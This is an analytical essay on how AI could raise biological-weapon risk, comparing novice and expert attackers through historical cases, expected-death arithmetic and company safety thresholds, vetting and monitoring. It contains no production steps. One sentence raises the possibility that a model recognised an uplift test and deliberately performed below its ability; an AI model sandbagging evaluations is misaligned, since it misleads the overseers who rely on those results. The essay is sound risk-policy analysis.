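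Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson studied lone attackers who were interested in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Righetti cites their finding that lone actors typically choose simpler plots. This supports the view that most would-be killers will use an easier weapon, even if a biological one becomes somewhat less difficult. But AI could change which plots they choose by making complicated ones simpler. Ackerman was one of Righetti's reviewers, although Righetti kept the individual answers anonymous.

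Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* emphasises hands-on skills that people find hard to learn from written instructions. This is a reason to doubt that AI will raise novices' success rate much. It doesn't support the claim that intent is the main limit, since a shortage of skill would stop even highly motivated people. The critics who reply that such evidence is out of date are also arguing about skill.

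Righetti also cites Gregory Koblentz, who warns that cognitive biases can distort forecasts of these attacks. One is availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Vivid stories about engineered plagues could make an attack seem more likely than it is, while the lack of any real example could make it seem impossible.

Those who take the motive more seriously point to people whose aims an epidemic would serve. Torres identifies apocalyptic believers, people who hate humanity, and radical environmentalists who want a smaller population, and quotes some who openly welcome the idea of a deadly disease. People who act alone may also have fewer allies they would hesitate to kill. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt might happen once in a generation.

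Intent can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and public shootings inspires imitators. One widely reported biological attack could similarly raise the intent rate for several years, so an average from a quiet period would underestimate the rate in those years. But the publicity around the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS, and one of Righetti's reviewers thought the pandemic would put people off them.

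### When almost anyone could attack

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials, so that almost anyone could destroy a city. Most people still wouldn't want to, but Bostrom argued that the world contains an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. If enough people have the means, some of the people in this residual will have the means too.

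If eight billion people could each destroy a city, and only one in a billion did so each year, the world would lose eight cities a year. People's general unwillingness to commit mass murder would not be enough to prevent these attacks.

However, Bostrom's example assumes that almost everyone can succeed, which is disputed for biological weapons. In Righetti's scenario, about 1.1 million people could carry out an attack, so the same rate of one in a billion produces one attack every 900 years. Bostrom's thought experiment shows that if nearly everyone were capable of an attack, the fact that few people want to attack wouldn't protect us, but it doesn't show how close AI would bring us to that situation.

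In a draft paper, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) consider how the danger grows as more people gain access to a technology. They leave motives aside and start from the same formula as Sotos, in which each person or group with access has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe each year. For example, if 100 agents each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year, the risk of a catastrophe reaches 10% in about 100 years and 95% in about 3,000.

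They object that Sotos kept the number of agents constant, although falling prices should increase it. If the number doubled every two years, making intent ten times rarer would delay any given level of yearly risk by less than seven years. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on intent being rare, as long as the doubling continues. But the doubling must eventually stop, because the number of people is limited and many of them can't afford a laboratory.

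Giving every agent the same chance also means that the ten-thousandth person to gain access is as dangerous as the first. Righetti assumes instead that the people who gain the ability through AI are mostly less inclined to use it than the biologists who already had it. On his central values, the AI system would increase the number of capable people ninefold but the expected number of attacks only about fourfold, if nobody's intent changed.

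## Whether experts cause the most severe attacks

The calculations so far use the same average death toll for a successful attack, whoever carries it out (500,000 in the GovAI estimate). But the best-known biological attackers were not complete novices. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior biodefence researcher, and people with graduate degrees worked on Aum Shinrikyo's weapons. If attacks by trained people are much deadlier, a few experts could add more expected harm than millions of novices.

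### Who carried out past attacks, and how many people died

| Case | Who did the technical work | Resources | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | A nurse and other members of a religious commune | The commune's money | None |
| Aum's biological programme, Japan, 1990s | Members with graduate degrees | Part of about $60 million | None known |
| Aum's nerve-agent attack, Tokyo, 1995 | Members with graduate degrees | Part of the same $60 million | 13 |
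| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | A senior biodefence researcher (suspected) | A government laboratory (suspected) | 5 |
| Rhodesian chemical and biological programme, 1970s | State programme | State budget | Hundreds |
| Soviet anthrax accident, 1979 | State programme | Part of about $35 billion | 66 |

Aum shows that training and money don't guarantee success. Righetti puts Aum's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation. Its trained staff tried several times to produce biological weapons and failed, and the group turned to the nerve agent sarin. It meant to kill thousands of people on the Tokyo subway but killed 13. Al-Qaeda spent far less, about $900,000, on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000.

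The anthrax letters are better evidence that experts are more dangerous. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, more than half of the nine people who died from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. But this is a single case, and the suspect died before trial.

The Rajneeshees, a religious group in conflict with its neighbours, made hundreds of people ill without killing anyone. The nurse involved had some medical training but wasn't an expert in making weapons, so the case doesn't clearly count as an attack by either novices or experts.

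Governments have killed many more people with biological weapons than terrorists have. Japan's biological warfare programme killed thousands in occupied China before and during the Second World War, and Rhodesia's programme killed hundreds of African nationalists. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*, even an accident at a Soviet weapons facility killed 66 people, more than any biological attack by terrorists.

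Collections that include obscure cases give a less dramatic picture. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998) investigated alleged uses, thefts and threats involving biological agents. By the 2001 revision, Carus had researched more than 270 twentieth-century cases. Of 54 alleged terrorist cases, he could substantiate only 27. He found plenty of evidence that some people wanted to kill on a large scale, but they lacked the ability.

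Righetti cites Carus's count of 14 terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired an agent. The University of Maryland's database, which covers later years, records 26 successes in 130 attempts, a much lower rate. Acquiring an agent is also far from being able to kill many people with it. Carus notes that terrorists and criminals have used agents of little or no military value.

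*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a newer edition of the Maryland database, which contains 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including plots that never became attacks. Only 28 of the 284 attacks or attempted attacks used a biological agent. At least 65 attacks, most of them presumably chemical, killed 546 people, or about eight per fatal attack.

The Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters together killed 18 people, about 3% of that total. We can't tell from the totals how much training those responsible for the other deaths had. However, Binder concludes that the vast majority of ideologically motivated attackers, including the successful ones, had little technical ability. He found that sophisticated biological cases were extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. So experts stand out among the few sophisticated biological attacks, but they don't obviously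 account for most deaths from unconventional weapons.

### What past attacks can't show about AI

Nearly all of these attacks happened before AI could have helped anyone make a weapon. If biological weapons were too difficult for novices to make, most of the people who succeeded would have been experts. We can't conclude that novices would still fail if AI removed the difficulty.

In the GovAI estimate, trained biologists account for 74% of the baseline risk but only 12% of the added risk. If ten such attacks had already happened, we would expect trained biologists to have carried out about seven of them, whether AI was about to multiply graduates' chance of success by 11 or leave it unchanged. Past attacks are therefore evidence about the baseline risk, but we can't infer from them which group will account for most of the added risk.

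If experts stand out in the sophisticated cases because they were more capable, AI could erode their lead by making the work easier, but they might keep it if they were simply more interested in these weapons. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, describes a study in which Guarrieri and Meisel compared extremists who had pursued chemical or biological weapons with other extremists. They found no evidence that education affected whether extremists pursued these weapons. This slightly favours ability as the explanation, but they call the study exploratory, and a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

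There are also very few cases to learn from. A teaching text on *biological warfare and bioterrorism* mentions six commonly identified incidents, so reclassifying even one can change the pattern. For example, if the anthrax suspect was innocent and the real attacker had no scientific training, the main example of a deadly attack by an expert would actually be the work of a novice.

Researchers may also have studied an unrepresentative set of attackers. Binder and Ackerman (2021) observed in *Pick Your POICN* that most scholarship on these weapons relied on theory or on a handful of prominent cases. A case tends to become prominent because the attackers killed people, belonged to a strange organisation or had impressive qualifications. Someone who failed alone and gave up is unlikely to be written about at length. This makes attackers in general look more skilled than they are.

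But some successful attacks may also be missing from the record. Carus points out that virtually all biological terrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because they need the outbreak to look natural. Public health investigators initially got the cause of the Rajneeshee poisonings wrong, and the first official account appeared in 1997, 13 years after the attack. A more skilled attacker might have gone unnoticed.

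The biggest gap in the evidence is that no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. We can study failed attempts, but we can't compare the death tolls of epidemics started by experts with those of epidemics started by novices. Deaths from poisonings and contaminated letters are a poor guide to what would happen with a contagious disease.

### What AI may not supply

The historical cases are still some evidence that knowledge is hard to turn into a weapon. Aum had trained staff, a large budget and the persistence to try several agents, but it failed to make a working biological weapon. By Righetti's figures, it spent about as much as the biological weapons programmes of South Africa ($30 million) and Iraq ($80 million). An AI model can explain a procedure, but it can't easily give someone a place to work, money or reliable colleagues.

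This is a good reason to doubt that AI would make almost anyone dangerous. But it doesn't clearly show that experts are the greater concern, because a biologist working alone lacks an organisation too. If money and organisation matter more than knowledge, we should worry less about lone attackers, whether novices or experts, and more about groups.

Many of those groups consist of novices. Formal organisations were behind 64% of the events in Binder's data, individuals behind 14% and small independent cells behind 8%, with the type of attacker unknown in the rest. Binder also found that attackers generally lack chemical or biological skills, so many organised groups must have people and money but little technical knowledge. AI might help such a group more than it would help a lone graduate or a lone PhD, because knowledge would be the main thing the group lacked.

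Given that possibility, Aum's case bears on novices as well as experts. A future group with Aum's budget might not need to recruit biology graduates. However, most of the organised groups in the database wanted chemical weapons. At least 43% of the recorded attacks took place during an active insurgency, in which insurgents may find a battlefield weapon more useful than a disease that could spread to their own side.

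Working in a group can also make attackers easier to catch. Righetti cites research in which terrorist groups went an average of 370 days between their first preparation and arrest, while lone attackers went 1,900 days. More people can do more work, but any one of them can make a mistake or talk to the police. He also cites a 2024 assessment in which Rose and colleagues gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of producing a pandemic pathogen and "somewhat capable groups" only 40–50%. These are expert judgements and the ranges are close, but they give little support to the idea that a small group is always more capable than a person working alone.

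The GovAI estimate includes only people who could pay for a laboratory and already assumes that most who try will give up, so we shouldn't count the value of persistence again. If Aum's failures suggest that the estimate's success rates are too high, we should lower them for experts as well as novices. The comparison would change only if the correction were larger for one group.

### How severity depends on the weapon

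Once a contagious disease is spreading, the death toll depends mainly on the virus, the population's immunity and the public health response. A novice could therefore kill about as many people as an expert who released the same virus.

Experts could still do better at the earlier stages. Righetti bases his estimate that 20% of released viruses would cause an epidemic partly on three guesses:

> 40% (some known design could cause an epidemic) × 50% (the attacker identifies it) × 80% (the outbreak takes off) = 16%

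Skill can't change the first number, since a suitable design either exists or doesn't. If the other two describe a novice, a perfect expert would raise them both to 100%, and the chance of an epidemic would rise from 16% to 40%. The expert's attack would then be 2.5 times as deadly on average, if the epidemics were the same size. But if novices were much worse, identifying the right design 20% of the time and starting an outbreak 50% of the time, their chance of causing an epidemic would be only 4%, and a perfect expert's attack would be ten times as deadly as theirs.

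The typical reviewer of the GovAI estimate expected the chance of an epidemic to differ between the groups. But AI could also help attackers choose a virus. The test of attack plans in Righetti's main scenario covers that choice, so a system that did well on it would probably reduce the difference in severity as well as in success rates.

Skill matters much more for weapons that don't spread from person to person, because the attacker has to make enough of the weapon to reach every victim. The anthrax letters contained about five grams of material and killed five people. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack on Washington with 100 kilograms, or 20,000 times as much, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a group with at least moderate resources could plausibly carry out such an attack.

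If AI helped novices only with small attacks of this kind, the number of novices would do little to make up for the low severity. Fatal attacks in the Maryland database killed eight people on average. At that rate, it would take about 120 fatal attacks a year to kill 1,000 people, and society would surely respond long before attacks became that frequent. The argument from numbers is therefore much stronger for contagious diseases than for anthrax, toxins or most chemical weapons.

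With a new agent, experts could cause more severe attacks than anyone else. Most of the people Righetti interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to discover a virus with pandemic potential, since professional research groups struggle to do so. An earlier calculation showed that if AI helped to discover a virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19, and only PhDs could use it, they would account for about 60% of the added risk.

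Still, discovering an agent may require an expert even if making it does not. Once someone has published a design, or an AI model can produce one on request, the agent is new only in that nobody has released it yet. Righetti says one possible route for an attacker is to wait for other people's discoveries. If novices could do this, new discoveries would make their attacks more severe too.

### How much deadlier experts' attacks would have to be

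Under the GovAI values, experts add as much expected harm as novices if their attacks are 7.3 times as deadly, or 3.5 times as deadly if AI changes nobody's intent. The calculation behind these ratios starts with the 19,500 extra PhDs whom AI makes capable of an attack. Each has a 0.3-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year, which adds up to 5.85 extra attacks over 1,000 years.

For novices, we need to subtract the attacks that would have happened without AI, because their intent rate also doubles:

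> Graduates: (572,000 × 0.06 per million) − (52,000 × 0.03 per million) = 0.03276 extra attacks per year
>
> Others: (520,000 × 0.02 per million) − (52,000 × 0.01 per million) = 0.00988 extra attacks per year

Together these give 42.64 extra attacks per 1,000 years. Dividing by 5.85 gives the ratio of 7.3.

If AI doesn't change anyone's intent, novices carry out only 20.28 extra attacks per 1,000 years and the break-even ratio falls to about 3.5. It changes further under other assumptions:

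| What AI changes | How many times as deadly experts' attacks must be |
|---|---|
| Novices' intent doubles (main scenario) | 7.3 |
| Nobody's intent changes | 3.5 |
| Everyone's intent doubles | 2.4 |
| Nobody's intent changes, and novices' success rates rise half as much | 1.7 |

The first two figures would be about 9 and 4.3 with the operational success rates in Righetti's summary, which differ slightly from those in his main text.

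A ratio of 7.3 is hard to reach if both groups use known viruses. In the estimate, a novice's attack kills 500,000 people on average, so an expert's would have to kill about 3.6 million. That could happen if 40% of experts' attacks caused an epidemic, instead of 20%, and those epidemics killed nine million people on average, instead of 2.5 million. Both figures are close to the top of his 90% intervals, and they would have to hold for the average expert, not just the best one.

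A ratio of 3.5 is easier to believe. Experts' attacks would be that deadly if 35% of them caused an epidemic and each epidemic killed five million people. The calculation already assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack. If they were 20 times as likely, their attacks would need to be only about 1.7 times as deadly.

The size of the novices' gain matters just as much. If intent stays the same, the break-even ratio falls by about 0.35 for each percentage point by which the graduates' rise in laboratory success is smaller, as long as other novices' gains shrink in proportion. With a rise of three points, the ratio is roughly one, which matches the earlier break-even for laboratory success. The 2025 laboratory trial showed no sign of a gain as large as ten points. So I think the objection is strong for models that help novices only modestly, and weaker for the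 highly capable system in Righetti's main scenario.

All these ratios refer to experts working alone or in tiny teams. A state or a large organisation could cause far more deaths per attack, but to estimate the risk that AI adds, we would also need to know how often one would attack and how much AI would help it. The severity of these attacks raises that added risk only if AI makes them more likely or worse.

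### Why extinction might change the answer

In an expected-harm calculation, killing all eight billion people counts as 8,000 times as bad as killing one million. Someone concerned mainly with human extinction would say it is much worse than that, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. On this view, a tiny chance of killing everyone can matter more than a large chance of killing millions.

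In the main scenario, experts would add more extinction risk than novices if each of their attacks was more than 7.3 times as likely as a novice's to cause extinction. This is the same ratio as before, but it is much easier to reach. A known virus might kill millions of people whoever released it, yet have almost no chance of killing everyone. If extinction would require a new agent that only experts could make, each novice attack would have close to zero chance of causing it, and novices would add little extinction risk despite their numbers.

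The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's attack has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a novice's has a one-in-a-billion chance. Experts would then add about 137 times as much extinction risk as novices. But with eight billion people alive, the extinction risk from experts would equal only 47 expected deaths a year, while novices would add about 21,000 a year through ordinary epidemics.

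A person who counts only expected deaths would still worry far more about novices. Experts' attacks would matter more overall only to someone who regards extinction as about 400 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Many people who care about future generations would accept a multiple that large, since billions of people could be born in every future century. Others would reject it, or would be reluctant to decide the question using probabilities that nobody can measure.

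Even those who accept the multiple have reason to worry about novices. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on novices being unable to get the most dangerous agents. An AI model that could both design such an agent and coach people in the laboratory might enable novices to get one. A novice's attack could then be about as likely to cause extinction as an expert's, and novices would again account for most of the added risk because there are more of them.

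The motive also becomes rarer as the intended harm grows. A government might want a terrible weapon to deter its enemies, but it has no reason to kill its own population. A team of scientists would need several members willing to end humanity and able to keep the plan secret. If AI let one person do that team's work, one willing person among all the model's users would be enough to attempt the attack.

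Some evidence suggests that extreme outcomes are especially hard to bring about. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest. Righetti speculates that this may be because such a virus is so hard to design deliberately. If that is right, the total risk of extinction is lower, but a larger share of it probably comes from the few people who could design one. How long they remain few depends on whether AI can supply the design or only help people who already know how to produce it.

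## Whether the argument justifies putting the first threshold at novices

Even if novices end up accounting for most of the risk that AI adds, a company still has to decide when its safeguards should begin, because a model may help other groups before it helps novices.

### Whether a novice threshold comes too late

Critics of novice thresholds argue that experts benefit from a model before novices do. An expert knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and already has the hands-on skill to act on right ones. By the time a model can get a novice through the whole process, earlier models may have been helping experts for months or years. If safeguards begin only then, companies can keep releasing better models without them in the meantime. The critics would rather treat help to experts as an early warning.

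The usual reply, the argument from numbers, is that there are so few experts that helping them might matter little, even if models can help them first. The critics answer that this doesn't settle when to act. They add that many people have some training and lack only one or two specific things, which a model could supply long before it could coach a beginner.

Both sides can be right, and Righetti's figures give a rough idea of how many deaths might result from waiting until models help novices. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success rate adds 5.85 attacks per 1,000 years, or about 2,900 expected deaths a year at 500,000 deaths per attack. In his main scenario, novices add another 21,000 expected deaths a year. If models helped experts this much for two years before they helped novices, a novice threshold would come too late to prevent about 5,900 expected deaths. Starting at experts would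 prevent more deaths, provided the same safeguards worked against everyone, but legitimate users would face restrictions for two more years.

On the same figures, though, a company that noticed its AI's help to novices four months late would miss about 7,100 expected deaths, so noticing it promptly matters more than covering those two years.

Companies haven't waited for a novice to succeed before adding safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, yet the eight-week trial, whose participants used both models, found no clear gain for novices.

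But they came early only because both companies chose to be cautious. Anthropic has admitted that, for its lower threshold, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). A company under more commercial pressure could treat the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Trials of experts could give late warning too, however good they are, if their results take years to influence policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 specialists in June 2025, where one of them pointed out that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

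### Which kind of help to experts comes first

Whether experts benefit first depends on what they are trying to do. With a known weapon, a trained biologist may need only a few missing details, so a model could help them well before it could teach a novice everything. Anthropic's trials with experts are consistent with this. Anterola and colleagues report that experts' scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six months later.

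These results don't prove that experts gained first, because novices also improved on written work in 2025. The trials were small, and Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference may be noise, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

Novel weapons are different, because the model has to supply an ability that the expert lacks. OpenAI rates its newest models High in biology but not Critical, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its lower threshold but not its upper one. So in the companies' own judgement, models have become able to help novices with known weapons before they can help experts with novel ones. A threshold set at help with novel weapons would therefore give later warning than one set at novices.

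Denmark's biosecurity agency seems less sure of that order. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) describes a 2026 threat assessment in which the agency found that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background but significant help to competent people, above all in developing new weapons. The agency was considering AI built into specialised research tools as well as chatbots.

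Tests of a chatbot alone could miss this kind of help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software for planning and using other tools can make a system more capable than its underlying model. A company might find that its chatbot barely helps novices while a customer's research system, built on the same model, already helps experts design something new.

### Measuring help to experts

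Novices are easier to study than experts. The researchers who ran the eight-week trial could divide their beginners at random and expect two similar groups. But experts can range from a postdoc with three years of cell culture to a professor with 20 years of virology. If one group happens to get more of the professors, it may do better whether or not AI helps.

A large enough trial would solve this problem, because chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow. But few experts have weeks to spare. Some critics of novice trials therefore propose a *crossover design*, in which each expert does two similar tasks, one with only the internet and one with AI as well. The researchers compare each person's two results. Half the experts start with AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

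Suppose that a task takes 10 hours, AI saves four hours, and practice on one task saves two hours on the next. Experts who start without AI take 10 hours on the first task and four on the second, a difference of six. Experts who start with AI take six hours on the first and eight on the second, a difference of two. The average difference is four hours, which is the time AI saves.

A crossover trial needs far fewer people than a trial with two separate groups. If AI helps everyone by a similar amount, the trial with separate groups needs 2 ÷ (1 − r) times as many participants for the same precision, where r is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. The more experts differ from one another, the higher r will be. At r = 0.8, a crossover trial with 20 experts is as precise as a trial with separate groups and 200 experts in total.

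Researchers already use crossover designs to study AI in other fields. For example, *Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (2025) sets out a crossover comparison of research summaries written by AI and by people. The design is meant to separate the effect of the summaries from differences between readers and from learning.

The main weakness is that people can't unlearn what AI has taught them. If the experts who start with AI remember a technique that saves them an hour on their second task, that task takes seven hours instead of eight, and the trial estimates that AI saves 3.5 hours instead of four. The two tasks also have to be equally hard, and everyone has to do twice as much work, so an eight-week project would take 16 weeks.

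Saving time also doesn't necessarily make people succeed more often, but it can if they would otherwise give up. On Righetti's curve for how long attackers persist, only 8% last a year. If AI shortened a one-year project by 40%, about 13% would last long enough to finish it. That is a substantial increase, even if AI only helped people do things they could eventually have done alone.

Sørensen worries that novices get so much attention because companies can easily test how much a model helps them. Ease of testing is indeed a bad guide to where the danger is. But if nobody can test for a threshold, a company can keep claiming that its models fall short of it, and outsiders can't prove otherwise.

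Help to novices is also hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, that current models haven't already mastered, and that outside experts accept. Companies often rely instead on questions that the model answers by itself. On one virology test, the best models in the paper's comparison scored about 52% and human experts about 22%. These scores suggest that a model could teach an expert something, but they don't measure how much it would help an expert or a novice in a laboratory.

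### Matching the safeguards to the attacker

A threshold is useful only if crossing it triggers safeguards that work against the people the model helps. Refusals probably work best against novices. A novice needs help with almost everything and may not know how to make up for what the model refuses to provide. A trained scientist needs less help, and their intent can't be determined from ordinary questions, which Sørensen points out can look the same as those of legitimate colleagues.

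Companies can learn more by checking accounts over time. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which it blocked users whose work could support the development of biological weapons. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the people involved were working scientists. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts, but it couldn't establish whether anyone intended harm.

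These cases show that monitoring can identify trained people doing worrying work. They aren't evidence that trained people are more likely to attack, because a search for advanced biology will mostly find people trained in it.

The uncertainty about intent is also hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose that monitoring caught every would-be attacker among the 150,000 PhDs in Righetti's estimate and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others each year. It would flag about 150 innocent scientists a year. Righetti expects one of the 150,000 PhDs to attempt an attack about once every 22 years, so monitoring would flag more than 3,000 innocent people for every attacker. A company could reasonably ask a flagged scientist for an explanation, but if it assumed the scientist was planning an attack, it would usually be wrong.

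Vetted access means a company offers its most capable biology tools only to people whose identity and work it has checked. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends that unverified users not get advanced biological capabilities by default. Vetting should be a strong barrier to novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It may not stop a malicious expert with a genuine job, since the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters would presumably have passed the checks.

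Vetting could still help with experts, because a scientist who has given a real name and employer has more reason to fear getting caught. The most specialised group is also fairly small, since the Danish assessment, as Sørensen reports it, estimates that at most 30,000 people worldwide have a virology doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Companies would need to renew their checks, though. Sørensen fears that AI could put trained scientists out of work, and they would then have less to lose by misusing their skills.

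All these safeguards hinder legitimate researchers, and refusals probably hinder them most. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced that the model would answer more everyday questions about health and biology. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't "yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and promised to give biologists vetted access.

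Vetted access hinders an established laboratory less than a blanket refusal would, but it could exclude students, hobbyists and scientists at little-known institutions. Sørensen says, for example, that SpliceCraft, a program for designing DNA, can no longer use a frontier model. Britain is trying to reduce the conflict between safety and research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that its new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on both medical research and preventing misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

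If safeguards work better against novices than against experts, experts will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose safeguards prevented 90% of the attacks that AI would add among novices but only 30% of those among experts. In Righetti's main scenario, the novices' added attacks would fall from 42.6 to 4.3 per 1,000 years, and the experts' from 5.9 to 4.1. Experts would then account for almost half of the remaining added risk, up from 12%. A novice threshold can therefore be a good first step even if it leaves much of the remaining risk with experts.

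### Other thresholds for the same model

The choice of threshold matters most for a model that helps trained people substantially and novices barely. Suppose that such a model doubles the PhDs' laboratory success rate but multiplies everyone else's by only 1.3. If nobody's intent changes, Righetti's other values give the following added risk:

| | Laboratory success rate | Extra attacks per 1,000 years | Extra expected deaths per year |
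|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 20% → 40% | 5.85 | 2,925 |
| STEM graduates | 1% → 1.3% | 0.47 | 234 |
| Others | 0.1% → 0.13% | 0.16 | 78 |
| Total | | 6.47 | 3,237 |

Experts account for 90% of this added risk. A novice threshold probably wouldn't trigger, because few people would call a rise of 0.3 percentage points meaningful. A cautious company might still act, but only if it treated the experts' results as a sign of what novices could do.

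**A threshold at partly trained people** would be based on how much a model helps someone such as a biology graduate with a year of laboratory work. Critics of novice thresholds want to pay more attention to this group, which is larger than the pool of PhDs and more capable than complete beginners. A model that raised such a person's chance of success from 5% to 10% would reach a threshold set at five percentage points.

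However, published definitions of partial training can be very broad. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes testing people with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science. A graduate who has never worked in a laboratory would qualify, so this threshold might not trigger either.

The level of success a threshold requires matters as much as whether it is set at novices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company whose threshold requires "material uplift" without saying how much uplift is material. The threshold also requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. If that means succeeding more often than not, even Righetti's main scenario wouldn't meet the threshold, because only 11% of graduates succeed in the laboratory.

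**Separate thresholds for novices and experts** would avoid having to find one person who represents both. Participants in the meeting that the Federation of American Scientists convened thought a single approach would be difficult because spreading abilities to more people poses a different risk from amplifying what sophisticated people can do. OpenAI and Anthropic already have two levels, but helping experts with known weapons would not clearly trigger either one, because the upper levels concern novel weapons or damage far beyond past catastrophes. The companies would need to add a threshold for this kind of help.

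That threshold would need to be stated as a number. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading of its upper threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it cared about, and said it would probably revise the wording. A threshold set at double experts' success rate would be harder to reinterpret, and the example model would just reach it.

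A limit on total added expected deaths would apply regardless of who caused them. Anterola and colleagues favour basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, following a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues. If the limit were 1,000 added deaths a year, the example model would trigger safeguards because it would exceed the limit more than three times over.

Google DeepMind's threshold already comes close to this approach. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording refers to resources, not training, so a lone biologist with a small laboratory might count as such an actor, and the example model could reach the threshold.

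Nobody can calculate expected deaths with any confidence. Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can't yet set a usable limit for biology, because nobody has observed enough sophisticated attacks to estimate how often they would occur, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. If the example's total of 3,237 were off by up to a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from about 320 to 32,000. A company that wanted to release the model could choose assumptions that kept expected deaths below the limit.

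The limit also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number for exposure, which is one for public access, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download. But a single multiplier can hide differences between groups. If only vetted experts could use the example model, the 312 added deaths from novices would disappear, but the 2,925 from experts would remain unless vetting or monitoring stopped malicious experts.

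Even a rough limit could help a company set consistent thresholds for different groups. Using Righetti's values, a model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year if it raised the PhDs' laboratory success rate by about seven percentage points, or if it raised the graduates' rate by one point and everyone else's in proportion. The number of novices is therefore a good reason to limit their gain about seven times more strictly. But their threshold need not come first, because a model could raise experts' success rate by seven points before it raised novices' by one.

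A gain of one percentage point would also be hard to detect. If graduates' success rate rose from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, around 30 times as many as the eight-week trial had. For a rise from 20% to 27% among PhDs, the trial would need about 570 in each group, and a crossover design could reduce that further. Novices are easier to recruit, but a company enforcing the same limit on expected deaths for both groups might find it easier to test the experts.
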